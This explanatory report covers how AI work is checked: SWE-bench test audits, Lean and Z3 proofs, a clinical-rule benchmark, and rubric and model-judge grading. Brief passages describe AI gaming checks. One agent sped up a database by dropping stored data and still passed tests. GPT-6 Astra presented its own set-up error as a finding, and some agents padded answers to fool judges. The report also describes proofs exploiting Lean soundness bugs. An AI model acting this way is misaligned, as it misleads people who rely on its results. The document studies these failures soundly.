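Researchers have studied software tests more closely than any other executable check. A test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Much of the recent evidence comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real open-source projects. An AI agent receives a description of a bug or a requested change and writes a patch (a set of code changes). The patch counts as a success if it passes the tests developers wrote for the original fix. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that engineers screened.

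*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. The task was to pass a database password to another program as text. The original test used only a text password, so it accepted 25 patches that would fail on a numeric one. A new test with a numeric password rejected them.

The researchers strengthened the tests for the whole benchmark in two stages. They first added tests that ran relevant lines the existing tests had missed. They then had a model write plausible but wrong patches that still passed, and added tests to reject them. The first stage exposed failures on 198 of the 500 tasks, and the two stages together exposed failures on 251. Tests therefore need to run every relevant line and include inputs on which wrong code gives a different result. The final tests rejected 19.8% of the patches that had previously passed (2,184 of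 11,041). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

That figure depends on the new tests being correct. Yu and colleagues found that their tests for 53 tasks required details of the original fix that other correct patches might lack, and they corrected those tests. With those tasks excluded, the new tests still rejected 1,683 patches, about 15% of the total.

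Other audits give lower figures. Wu and colleagues report one in which 68 of 877 passing patches from three systems (7.8%) failed when run against all the available developer tests. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an analysis in which 12.75% of 251 patches from an older agent passed but were wrong. The audits used different agents and ways of finding errors, so there is no single false-accept rate for software tests. The verdict on a patch also depends on the program that runs the tests and reads their logs. In another audit that Wu and colleagues describe, repairing the log reader alone changed the verdicts on 79 patches for SWE-bench Verified.

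Tests written by AI systems are even weaker evidence, since the same misreading of the task can affect both the tests and the patch. One study in the same review checked patches for 449 tasks with AI-written tests and then with the benchmark's own tests, which the agent had not seen. Among patches that passed the AI-written tests, 22% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 33% of those from GPT-4o failed the benchmark's. The system then revised patches using feedback from the AI-written tests. For Claude, the number that passed those tests rose from 229 to 251, a net gain of 8 correct patches and 14 wrong ones. For GPT-4o, the net gain was 9 correct and 13 wrong. Revising work using feedback from a check can therefore produce more correct answers while making a pass weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

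### Rejecting correct code, and what maintainers would merge

For a fixed set of patches, adding tests can only reduce the number that pass, and the extra tests may reject correct patches as well as wrong ones. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) therefore checks whether a set of tests reproduces the original problem, rejects every wrong patch and accepts every correct one. Wu and colleagues report that the best AI-written tests reproduced the problem on 59% of tasks but met all three conditions on only 9%. This standard is strict, because a single misjudged patch fails the task. It also relies on the source benchmarks' own tests to decide which patches are correct.

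Differences from a reference answer aren't always errors either. The audit of 877 patches also compared each patch with the original fix on newly generated inputs, and 260 behaved differently. Reviewers examined 77 of these and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They could not decide about the other 51, often because the task did not specify the correct behavior.

Careful screening has not eliminated faulty tests. OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks to produce the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that problems with the tests remained and recommends a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The company withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the newer benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests rejected correct code because they required one way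 of writing the fix or something the task never mentioned. Others accepted incomplete fixes. Engineers named these weak tests as the main problem on 9.4% of tasks, while OpenAI's AI-assisted review did so on 4.1%, so the quality of a test can be hard to judge.

Passing the tests also doesn't mean that a project would want the code. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three projects review 296 AI-written patches without being told who had written them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. After adjusting for this inconsistency, METR still found that about half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not be merged. Maintainers' adjusted acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark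 scores.

Maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code, which the tests had missed. They rejected others because they were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, and no test covered either. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest model dated from late 2025, so METR does not conclude that they were incapable of acceptable work.

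### How much work executable checks can reach

Code is unusually well suited to checking by fixed rules. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, studied what people choose in seven fields, including which code changes projects merge and which press releases journalists pick up. They began with 940 features that a program could compute. On a stricter audit, only 17 tested a definite property, such as whether code passed its tests, and all 17 concerned code. Another 918 measured only the surface of a text. The program for judging a story's plot, for instance, used its length, its paragraphs and how often words ended in -ed or -ing.

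The researchers then built executable checks wherever they could and counted how many items each applied to:

| Material | Check | Share of items it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes | Added code parses | 94% |
| Code changes | Project's tests run on the patch | 3.7% |
| Mathematics solutions | Final answer matches a key | 46% |
| Public comments on regulations | Cited laws and rules exist | 11–13% |
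| Press releases | Web links work | 20% |
| Press releases | Financial figures match official filings | 0.6% |
| Research papers | Figures in tables are consistent | 8% |

The checks that apply to most items tend to establish little. Nearly all the code could be parsed, but code that parses can still do the wrong thing. Even where the checks on public comments applied, they predicted agencies' responses no better than chance. A comment can cite a real law and still fail to persuade anyone, so this result doesn't mean the checks missed errors. The sample also consists of texts that people judge partly by taste. Executable checks would apply to a much larger share of invoices, timetables or drug orders.

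### The case for fixed rules, and the reply

There is a strong case for using fixed rules to settle questions that have definite answers. A lookup can establish whether a cited paper exists, while asking a language model adds a chance of error for no benefit. A fixed rule gives the same result no matter how fluent the output is, and once written it costs little to run. When the rules give a wrong result, someone can find which rule is missing or mistaken and fix it for every later case. Cook points out that an AI that is right 90% of the time can be very valuable if its users can identify the other 10%.

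The objection is that such checks encourage people to focus on whatever is easiest to measure. A hospital could report that every summary has the right format and accurate dates without checking whether the summaries help doctors. The risk grows when developers train or select systems by their scores. Spangher and colleagues found that their programs captured between 13% and 80% of the predictable part of people's preferences, depending on the task. They also used two models to select from AI-written and human texts. One used only stated criteria, some of which a language model had to judge, and the other had also learned from people's choices. The second model's selections ranked at about the 70th percentile by the stated criteria, but the first model's selections ranked at only about the 60th percentile by the second model's scoring. Selecting by stated criteria alone thus seems to miss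 some of what people value, though nobody collected human verdicts on these texts.

This is a good argument against treating a pass as approval of the whole output, but it isn't a reason to leave questions with definite answers to judgement. A program can still confirm that every drug on the allergy list appears in a patient summary. It helps if checks can return "not checked" as well as "accept" and "reject". Otherwise, a program that compares press releases with financial filings could pass 99.4% of the releases without comparing a single figure.

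## Formal proof

A formal proof can show that an infusion pump's software keeps the flow within limits for every sensor reading, which tests on chosen inputs cannot do.

Suppose the limit is 50 ml an hour. A nurse can request a flow q of up to 200, and the software adds a correction c of between 0 and 3, which it works out from a pressure sensor. A language model writes:

flow = min(q, 50) + c

This code limits the request first and then adds the correction, so the flow can exceed 50. The correct version is flow = min(q + c, 50). Engineers can tell the two versions apart with a constraint solver, which searches for an input that breaks the limit, or with a proof assistant, which checks a proof that no such input exists.

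### Constraint solvers

A constraint solver such as Z3 takes the rules, the range of each input and the opposite of the property that engineers want. Here it searches for a q between 0 and 200 and a c between 0 and 3 that make the flow greater than 50. For the faulty version it returns a counterexample, such as q = 50 and c = 1, which gives 51. Anyone can run the software on those two numbers and see it fail. For the correct version no such numbers exist, because the smaller of two numbers cannot exceed 50 when one of them is 50. The solver proves by logic, without trying every input, that the flow never exceeds the limit. If the solver runs out of time or meets arithmetic it cannot decide, it returns "unknown".

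When rules concern a sequence of events, such as a patient's successive visits, engineers give the solver one copy of the rules for each step and search for a sequence that ends in a violation. This search covers only the chosen number of steps. To cover any number, they can try a proof by induction, which shows that if the property has held for several steps in a row, it will hold at the next.

### Proof assistants

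A proof assistant such as Lean takes an exact statement and a proposed proof written by a person or an AI. For the correct pump software, the proof could cite a library theorem that the minimum of two numbers is never greater than either of them, and apply it to q + c and 50. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier theorems. Users can also export a proof and check it with a different program (de Moura, 2026, *The State of Lean*). They don't need to trust the proof's author, so a language model can write the proof even though it makes mistakes.

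| | Constraint solver | Proof assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Rules, input ranges and a property | An exact statement and a proposed proof |
| What comes out | Proof, counterexample or "unknown" | Acceptance, or the step that fails |
| What users must trust | The solver and the translation of the rules | The kernel, the axioms and the definitions |

A rejected proof does not show that the statement is false, since a better proof may exist. Proof assistants take more work to use than solvers, but they can handle much richer statements, including research mathematics.

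### Errors in the tools

Lean's kernel has had serious bugs. One, which Lean (2026) fixed on 28 July, let a malicious program make the kernel accept any statement. Ramana Kumar had used it to publish an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the report, according to their account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. A second checker, nanoda, did not have this bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in nanoda. An honest author is unlikely to trigger such a bug by accident, but the risk is greater with AI systems whose training rewards them for every proof the checker accepts.

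*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a way to fool Lean without a kernel bug. The company found a case where Lean's logical definition of a text function gave an empty string but the compiled code gave a non-empty one. Together the two results imply a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved, including Fermat's theorem. Users can catch this trick by asking Lean to list the axioms behind a proof. The list for the bogus proof had Lean's three standard axioms and a fourth that required users to trust the compiler as well.

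A verified program also runs on software that the proof may not cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!) describes how a programmer fed random data to a verified compression program and found a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that the program runs on. One remedy is to prove properties of the compiled machine code. Users then no longer have to assume that the compiler is free of bugs, as Leip (2026) points out in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*.

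### CIV-Bench: a solver against judges, tests and doctors

*Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026), by researchers at the US health organisation Waymark, compares a solver with other ways of checking clinical rules. Its benchmark, CIV-Bench, has 832 invented rule sets, each with a safety property. One property is that missing critical information must never lower a patient's urgency. Another is that a documented social need must stay open between visits until someone resolves it. In 612 of the rule sets, some input or sequence of events violates the property, and in the other 220 nothing does. Of the 612 with violations, 528 are realistic clinical rules and 84 belong to a "stress tier" of harder logical problems.

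The researchers determined the correct verdicts without a solver, by trying every input or following every reachable state. They then ran Z3, two model judges (GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-8B, a small open model), and random testing with 1,000 inputs or event sequences per rule set.

| Method | Violations found (of 612) | False accepts | False rejects (of 220) | Average time per rule set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
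| Z3 solver | 612 | 0 | 0 | 0.003 s |
| GPT-5.5 | 612 | 0 | 0 | 5.9 s |
| Qwen3-8B | 602 | 6 | 11 | 30.2 s |
| Random testing | 569 | 43 | 0 | 0.004 s |

At these speeds the whole benchmark takes the solver about 2.5 seconds and GPT-5.5 about 82 minutes. All 17 of Qwen3-8B's wrong verdicts were in the stress tier, and on the realistic rules it found every violation, as GPT-5.5 did. (It missed ten violations in all, but the paper lists only six as false accepts and does not explain the other four.)

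Random testing often missed violations that depended on many conditions or visits. It found every violation that needed up to four, but only 57% of those that needed six and 36% of those that needed twelve. If a violation needs twelve particular answers to yes-or-no questions, a random input has a 1 in 4,096 chance of triggering it, and there is a 78% chance that 1,000 such inputs will all miss it. Of the 43 violations that random testing missed, 27 were in realistic rules, where a need or a treatment preference disappeared only after a specific sequence of visits.

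Three physicians independently examined 30 of the rule sets, 20 of which contained violations. By majority vote, they identified 16 of the 20 and raised one false alarm. They found every violation that needed up to three conditions, but only one of the four that needed six, and they often disagreed with one another. On the same 30 rule sets, the solver and the model judge found all 20 violations, and random testing found 18. The sample is small, and the task was closer to a logic puzzle than to treating patients, so we can infer little about the physicians' clinical judgement. But the result suggests that having doctors read through a set of rules is a poor way to find rare interactions between the rules.

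The researchers predicted in a preregistered plan that the solver would find more violations than the other methods, but it found no more than GPT-5.5. The solver's evidence of violations was no better either, because GPT-5.5 gave an example of every violation it reported, and each example broke the rule when the researchers ran it. The solver's advantage is that its "safe" verdict covers every possible input to the rule set being checked, whereas GPT-5.5's is a judgment. GPT-5.5's record is excellent, but it is still compatible with missing about 0.6% of violations in similar rule sets.

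That assurance depends on the verification software being correct. At one stage the researchers' program reported a solver timeout as "safe" instead of "unknown", and they found the error by comparing its verdicts with the correct ones.

### How one missing criterion sends a baby home

The researchers also translated three published guidelines into rules. One, from the American Academy of Pediatrics, covers babies aged 8 to 60 days who have a fever but look well. A baby of 21 days or younger must stay in hospital. An older baby must also stay if it has any of five warning signs: a temperature above 38.5 °C, a positive urine test, or a high level of C-reactive protein, procalcitonin or neutrophils (a type of white blood cell) in the blood. With 53 possible ages and five signs that are each present or absent, there are 53 × 2⁵ = 1,696 combinations.

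In a deliberately faulty version, the discharge rule omitted the neutrophil count. The solver searched for a baby who should stay in hospital under the guideline but would be discharged under the rules, and it returned a 22-day-old with a high neutrophil count and otherwise normal results. Any baby aged 22 to 60 days with those results would be wrongly discharged, which accounts for 39 of the 1,696 combinations. For the complete version, the solver proved that no baby who should stay in hospital under the guideline would be discharged.

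Random testing would almost certainly have caught this error too, and a program could have tried all 1,696 combinations. Solvers become necessary when there are too many inputs to try. Adding 40 more yes-or-no questions, for example, would multiply the number of combinations by about a trillion.

The proof would not show whether the guideline's thresholds or the data are right. If the hospital's software recorded a blood test that nobody had run as "normal", the rules could send a sick baby home even though the proof was valid.

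### When the specification misses the requirement

A proof that a drug pump never exceeds 50 ml an hour would also hold for a pump that delivers nothing. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a compression program with a proof that decompressing a file always restores the original. A program that left every file unchanged would also meet that specification. Lorica also recalls an AI agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and still passed the tests. A proof would have helped only if the specification required the database to keep its data.

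Specifications can also contain mistakes. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that covers all natural numbers a, b and c. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed, but it has no valid proof, so anyone who tries to write one will find out that something is wrong. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds.

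Readers may also assume that a proof covers more than it does. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a conjecture from 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more.

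One way engineers can narrow the gap between specification and requirement is traceability, or linking each clause of the specification to the sentence it comes from. In the guideline for babies with fever, this would have shown that the sentence on neutrophils had no matching clause. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes the same practice for a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry, where permanent tags connect every piece of Lean code to the original text.

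Test cases can show whether a specification is strict enough. A good specification for the pump, for example, should reject software that delivers nothing. When Google DeepMind verified code from the messaging app Signal, its researchers put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code. *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that the system proved both altered versions insecure. This is good evidence that the specification excludes those two errors, and weaker evidence that it excludes others.

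In independent restatement, two people write the specification separately, and a solver can search for an input on which the two versions disagree. If one writer had forgotten the neutrophil count, the solver could return the same 22-day-old. When Anthropic produced a proof of Fermat's theorem, a program confirmed that the statement matched the one already in Mathlib, Lean's main community library. However, if a dosing rule leaves out kidney function, two people who work from that rule will both leave it out of their specifications.

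### What AI has done to the cost of proof

Until recently, writing out a proof in enough detail for a computer to check took experts years. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) reports that 15 people spent six years doing this for the Feit–Thompson theorem, an important result about symmetry. An AI system from a team based at Tsinghua University did the same for that theorem and several later ones in seven months.

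Anthropic's September 2026 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days. Dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems, with only occasional high-level instructions from a person. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* notes that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard held a five-year grant for the same task. Checking such a large proof takes powerful hardware. The attempt described in the Xena post ran out of memory, and succeeded only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

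In October Axiom Math checked the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The original proof is about 15,000 pages long and was written by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. Most of the errors they found in the published work were minor, but 34 departures from it were substantial enough to need resolving. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe using a different argument in place of a faulty one.

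Checking of the theorem's statement has lagged behind the proof. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post says its author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest ones carefully. According to the post, the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

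Verified software used to take a lot of work to produce. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system core that withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* cites it as evidence that verification works in principle, but adds that proof effort has historically scaled badly with the size of a system. Even for a single algorithm, a method for merging polygons, NASA researchers wrote 700 intermediate results by hand when they verified it in 2021, according to The Context's *Opus 4.8 One-Shots an Algorithm With Its Proof* (2026). In 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a related algorithm, which finds where polygons overlap, and its proof in a single attempt.

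AI systems now also verify existing software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude started from the libraries' fuzz tests, which feed a program random data to make it crash, and turned each into a specification that covers every input up to a certain size. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 180 million lines of proof and hundreds of exposed bugs that the tests had missed. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover only 239 entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes and a model of one kind of processor running Linux. They show that the programs finish without crashing or misusing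 memory, but not that they return the right answer.

Google DeepMind's work on Signal, from November 2026, proves much richer properties, such as that an attacker who steals today's keys cannot read yesterday's messages. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues report in *AlphaProof Code* (2026) that the proof is 6.5 million lines long, and Schock says it took four weeks. It rests on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions that Lean cannot check against the real world. That is one line to trust for every 250 lines of proof, a big saving, but 26,000 lines is still a lot for people to review. The result also applies only to a test program for one-to-one messaging, not to the whole Signal library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

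### Safeguarded AI and the limits of formal statements

The British research agency ARIA wants to extend proof far beyond software. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 and runs to the end of 2027. Researchers would describe a system and its surroundings in a mathematical model and specify which behaviour is acceptable, for example by capping the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. An AI would then search for a certificate that the system meets the specification, and a small, trusted program would check the certificate, as with certifying algorithms.

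ARIA originally hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a mathematical "gatekeeper" of this kind. In the plan's May 2026 revision, Ammann explains that timely international agreement has become less likely, and that the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Later targets include power grids, supply chains and medical devices. Because AI progressed faster than expected, ARIA also moved £18 million from training models to building tools for proof. Ammann expects trust to rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs, and part of the programme aims to help people write and audit them.

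Critics object that most real requirements cannot be stated formally. The overlap of two polygons has a short, exact definition, as The Context observes, but much software does not. Even a cap on the probability of harm requires someone to decide what counts as harm and how much is acceptable, and it relies on a model that may misrepresent the world. ARIA funds research on how the people affected could make such decisions, which amounts to conceding that mathematics won't settle them. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* adds that organisations may not adopt verified code even when it exists.

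The usual reply is that nobody has to formalise the whole requirement. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* argues that designers should choose which decisions to verify by proof, such as never recommending two drugs that are dangerous together, and check free text in other ways. This is convincing where much of the danger comes from breaking a hard limit. It helps much less with the patient summary, where the main risk is leaving out something important, and hardly at all with the intelligence assessment. For the pump, engineers can, without defining good care, prove that the software never commands more than 50 ml an hour. They still have to test whether the motor delivers the commanded flow.

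## Grading against criteria by experts and models

Doctors can judge whether a one-page summary of a patient's record is good, but nobody can prove it, and a program can check only parts of the summary. The doctors' judgements are easier to compare if they all use the same rubric. They can score outputs against it themselves or leave the scoring to a model judge, a language model that decides whether the output meets each criterion.

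### How experts build a rubric

To evaluate a tool that summarises patient records, a hospital would first collect records like those the tool will handle, including difficult ones such as a long record that mentions an allergy on only one page. For each record, doctors would list what an acceptable summary must contain and give each criterion a weight. At least two people would then grade a sample of summaries independently, to show how much the grades depend on the grader. The hospital should set a pass mark before anyone sees the scores.

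*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics to grade AI agents on the work of junior investment bankers, such as building a spreadsheet model of a merger. A task takes a banker five hours on average, and a typical rubric has about 100 criteria. Two practising bankers graded the agents' work on 24 tasks. They agreed on 92.1% of the 2,464 criteria, and a senior reviewer settled the disagreements.

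Some of that agreement would occur by chance. The agents' work met 66.3% of the criteria, so two graders who each randomly marked that share as met would agree 55.3% of the time (0.663² + 0.337²). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. Here it is (92.1 − 55.3)/(100 − 55.3) = 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Expert grading is slow, which is the main reason for using model judges. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, needed about 500 hours of skilled work to label 2,458 criteria, or about 12 minutes each.

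### Making a criterion gradable

A criterion can be clearly worded but not give graders what they need to apply it. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rubric that awards ten points for "Totals are correct" when the task is to work out the totals of 30 invoices. One grader might add up all 30 invoices while another spot-checks three, and they might disagree about a total that leaves out tax. A gradable version would list the expected total for each invoice and specify whether it includes tax and how much rounding to allow. It would give a third of a point for each correct total, and a program could then do the grading.

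When a criterion needs judgement, a decision rule can make grading more consistent. Instead of leaving graders to decide whether a summary is "clear and sufficiently detailed", a hospital could ask whether it states why the patient was admitted and what the next doctor has to do. Aich and colleagues also warn against putting several qualities into one ten-point criterion, which leaves graders to invent their own partial credit, and against rewarding quantity with criteria such as "at least 10 pros", which an answer can satisfy with padding.

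The researchers introduced known faults into 60 expert-written rubrics and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault in each, or to say that there was none. It was right 57% of the time. It recognised only 18% of the sound rubrics as sound, and it failed on all 60 rubrics with the fault in "totals are correct". A statistical classifier identified 75% of the faults, but it used measurements of how each rubric differed from the original. The model never saw these measurements, and somebody with a faulty rubric wouldn't have them. It is probably safer to have two people try out a new rubric on real outputs and rewrite the criteria they disagree on.

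### Why an average can hide a fatal error

A rubric for patient summaries might have 20 criteria worth five points each. Summary A, which meets every criterion except the one about the penicillin allergy, would score 95. Summary B, which mentions the allergy but fails three minor criteria, would score 85.

| Rule for passing | A: allergy missing | B: three minor faults |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90 points | Passes | Fails |
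| Every criterion met | Fails | Fails |
| Allergy criterion met, and at least 80 points | Fails | Passes |

Only the last rule gives the result a doctor would want. Giving the allergy criterion more weight is a poor substitute. With a pass mark of 80 on a 100-point rubric, the criterion would have to be worth more than 20 points for missing it to guarantee a fail, and the rubric has room for at most four criteria that heavy.

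Aich and colleagues calculated how much of the score an answer could keep if it failed one essential criterion and met all the others. Averaged across rubrics, the worst case kept 95%. In 10 of the 48 rubrics they could test, less essential criteria tended to have heavier weights. However, a panel of five experts simulated by a language model decided which criteria were essential, and some of the ten results may be due to chance.

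A model's average score on a benchmark can be much higher than the share of tasks it fully completes. EconoTimes' *Rox's Revenue Bench Finds Leading AI Models Fully Complete Only About 30%* (2026) describes a company's own benchmark of 36 sales tasks, on which most leading models averaged 85% to 91% but fully completed only about 30% of the tasks. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Claude Fable 5 led on another set of 91 tasks but fully solved only 3% of them. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that can be found only by combining several sources. We should expect a large gap with long rubrics, because a model that meets each of ten criteria 90% of the time, independently, meets all ten only 35% of the time.

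If an output must meet every criterion, good work can fail over minor faults. About one in six of the bankers' criteria concerned appearance, such as fonts and layout, so a sound merger model with the wrong font would fail. It is usually better to make a few criteria mandatory and set a pass mark for the rest.

### Epoch AI's study of real work

The research group Epoch AI grades models by the standards it applies to its own staff. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, count this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece if an employee had submitted it.

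In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra had to test other models. It allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models. A report like this could meet most criteria for layout, method and clarity even though one of its main findings came from a mistake in the set-up.

The next month Epoch tested six newer models, again grading their work by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. A high benchmark score therefore did not guarantee acceptable work.

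### How accurately models apply a rubric

Peng and colleagues compared 18 model judges with human graders on research reports and on records of coding agents' work, which were about seven times as long. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of met criteria that a grader accepts and the share of unmet criteria that it rejects. Random guessing would score 50%. On research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 94.7% and the human graders scored 94.5%. On coding records, GPT-5.4 scored 89.4% and the human graders scored 90.5%.

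The comparison slightly favours the human graders, because the researchers rechecked only the criteria on which the graders disagreed and treated their shared answers as correct. Peng and colleagues had also removed about 6% of the criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, so judges would probably do worse with a hospital's first draft of a rubric.

Some judges accepted partial fulfilment of a criterion, and others added demands that it did not contain. In an example based on a real case, the criterion was that an assistant should not disclose its hidden instructions. The assistant refused to reveal a secret key but told the user about the hidden rule against revealing it, and the judge passed the answer because the key had stayed secret. The same model could make both errors, depending on the kind of work. GPT-5.4 often turned optional steps into requirements when it graded coding records,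 but it accepted near-matches in research reports.

Asking a judge the same question three to five times and taking the majority verdict improved accuracy, but further votes added little because repetition can't remove an error the judge makes every time. Grading four or five criteria in one request lowered every tested judge's accuracy on coding records, often by ten points or more. But Dücker and colleagues found that their own judge, Gandalf, did slightly better with 16 criteria at a time than with four, at about a third of the cost. This may be because Gandalf is an agent that opens the files itself and can reuse what it finds, while the judges in the other study had to search one long text.

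Gandalf disagreed with the final human verdict on 9.2% of the banking criteria. Its error rate was 4.8% for comparing a figure with its source, but about 16% for assessing visual presentation and 15% for tracing a value from one file to another. Archipelago, an existing judge that reads a text copy of the files, was nearly as accurate, with an error rate of 10.3%. On a second set of tasks, such as managing schedules and contacting people, Archipelago's error rate rose to 21.8%, compared with 5.3% for Gandalf, which could check whether a message had been sent. Gandalf's developers ran this comparison, and the second dataset is not public.

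Gandalf cost about 41 cents a task with a cheap model. Newer models were not always better at grading. GPT-6.1-Sol scored lower than the older GPT-5.4-Mini on the study's main measure, which is higher when a grader finds unmet criteria without marking met ones as unmet.

### When the experts themselves agree less

Physicians agree with one another much less than the bankers did. In HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, two to five physicians judged whether an answer met a criterion in each of 29,511 cases. HealthBench measures agreement with macro F1. F1 is high when a grader finds most of the met criteria and seldom marks others as met. Macro F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for unmet criteria, which, as *ClinConsensus* (2026) explains, stops the more common verdict from dominating the result.

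HealthBench's original grader was GPT-4.1. In a later test, *MeditronFO* (2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.698 for the open model Gemma-4-31B scored against physicians, and 0.672 for physicians scored against one another. If half the criteria were met and errors fell evenly on both sides, 0.672 would mean agreement on only about two-thirds of the criteria. So the model agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another, but that agreement is limited. Gemma was also more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for a particular conversation. The difference varied by type of criterion, so a fixed adjustment does not make the two graders' scores comparable.

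A test of a judge therefore needs a human baseline. *LiveMedBench* (2026) uses the agreement between two physicians. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) has three senior physicians label the same criteria as the automated grader. It accepts the grader if either the grader's macro F1 is no lower than the physicians' lower quartile or its 95% confidence interval includes their average. A smaller sample widens the interval and makes the second condition easier to meet, so anyone who adopts this rule should set a minimum sample size.

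### Judges that favour their own work

Model judges can favour their own output. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce this bias and could make it worse. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) gave identical stories to models trained to have different characters and had them grade the stories. The judge's character changed the scores, but judges only slightly favoured stories from their own character or model family. A hospital can reduce the risk of bias by choosing a judge from a different family than the model that writes the summaries, but it should still compare some of the judge's grades with doctors' grades.

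AI agents can also exploit a judge by offering several answers so that one might match. Mercor (2026), which runs a benchmark of professional tasks, hand-labelled 1,407 rubric items to tune a judge that gives no credit for this tactic.

### Reviewers that change the answer

Some AI reviewers replace an answer they judge to be wrong instead of grading it. In *Who Should Verify?*, Bui and Mai (2026) had one model draft answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions and two others review the drafts. Each reviewer had answered 803 of the questions correctly on its own.

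| | Haiku-4-5 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when working alone | 803 | 803 |
| Correct in the draft | 786 | 786 |
| Errors repaired | 98 | 93 |
| Correct answers spoiled | 122 | 66 |
| Correct after review | 762 | 813 |

One reviewer finished with 51 more correct answers than the other, almost entirely because the other changed far more correct answers to wrong ones. Reviewing with Haiku-4-5 was worse than releasing the draft unchecked. A model's own accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well it reviews, and a team should count how many answers a reviewer fixes and how many it makes wrong on a sample of real drafts. The difference is not always this large. Across the study's multiple-choice questions, choosing the procedure by auditing the reviewed answers raised accuracy by 2.94 percentage points over choosing the reviewer that scored best on its own, but on a set of numerical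 reports it made no difference.

Comparing reviewers also doesn't show whether the better one is good enough. Bui and Mai compared two procedures on 48 reports about electricity demand in Singapore. To prove that the procedures were equally accurate, they needed to recheck only the five reports on which the two disagreed. Rechecking all 48 showed that each procedure was right on only eight.

### Correcting a judge's pass rate

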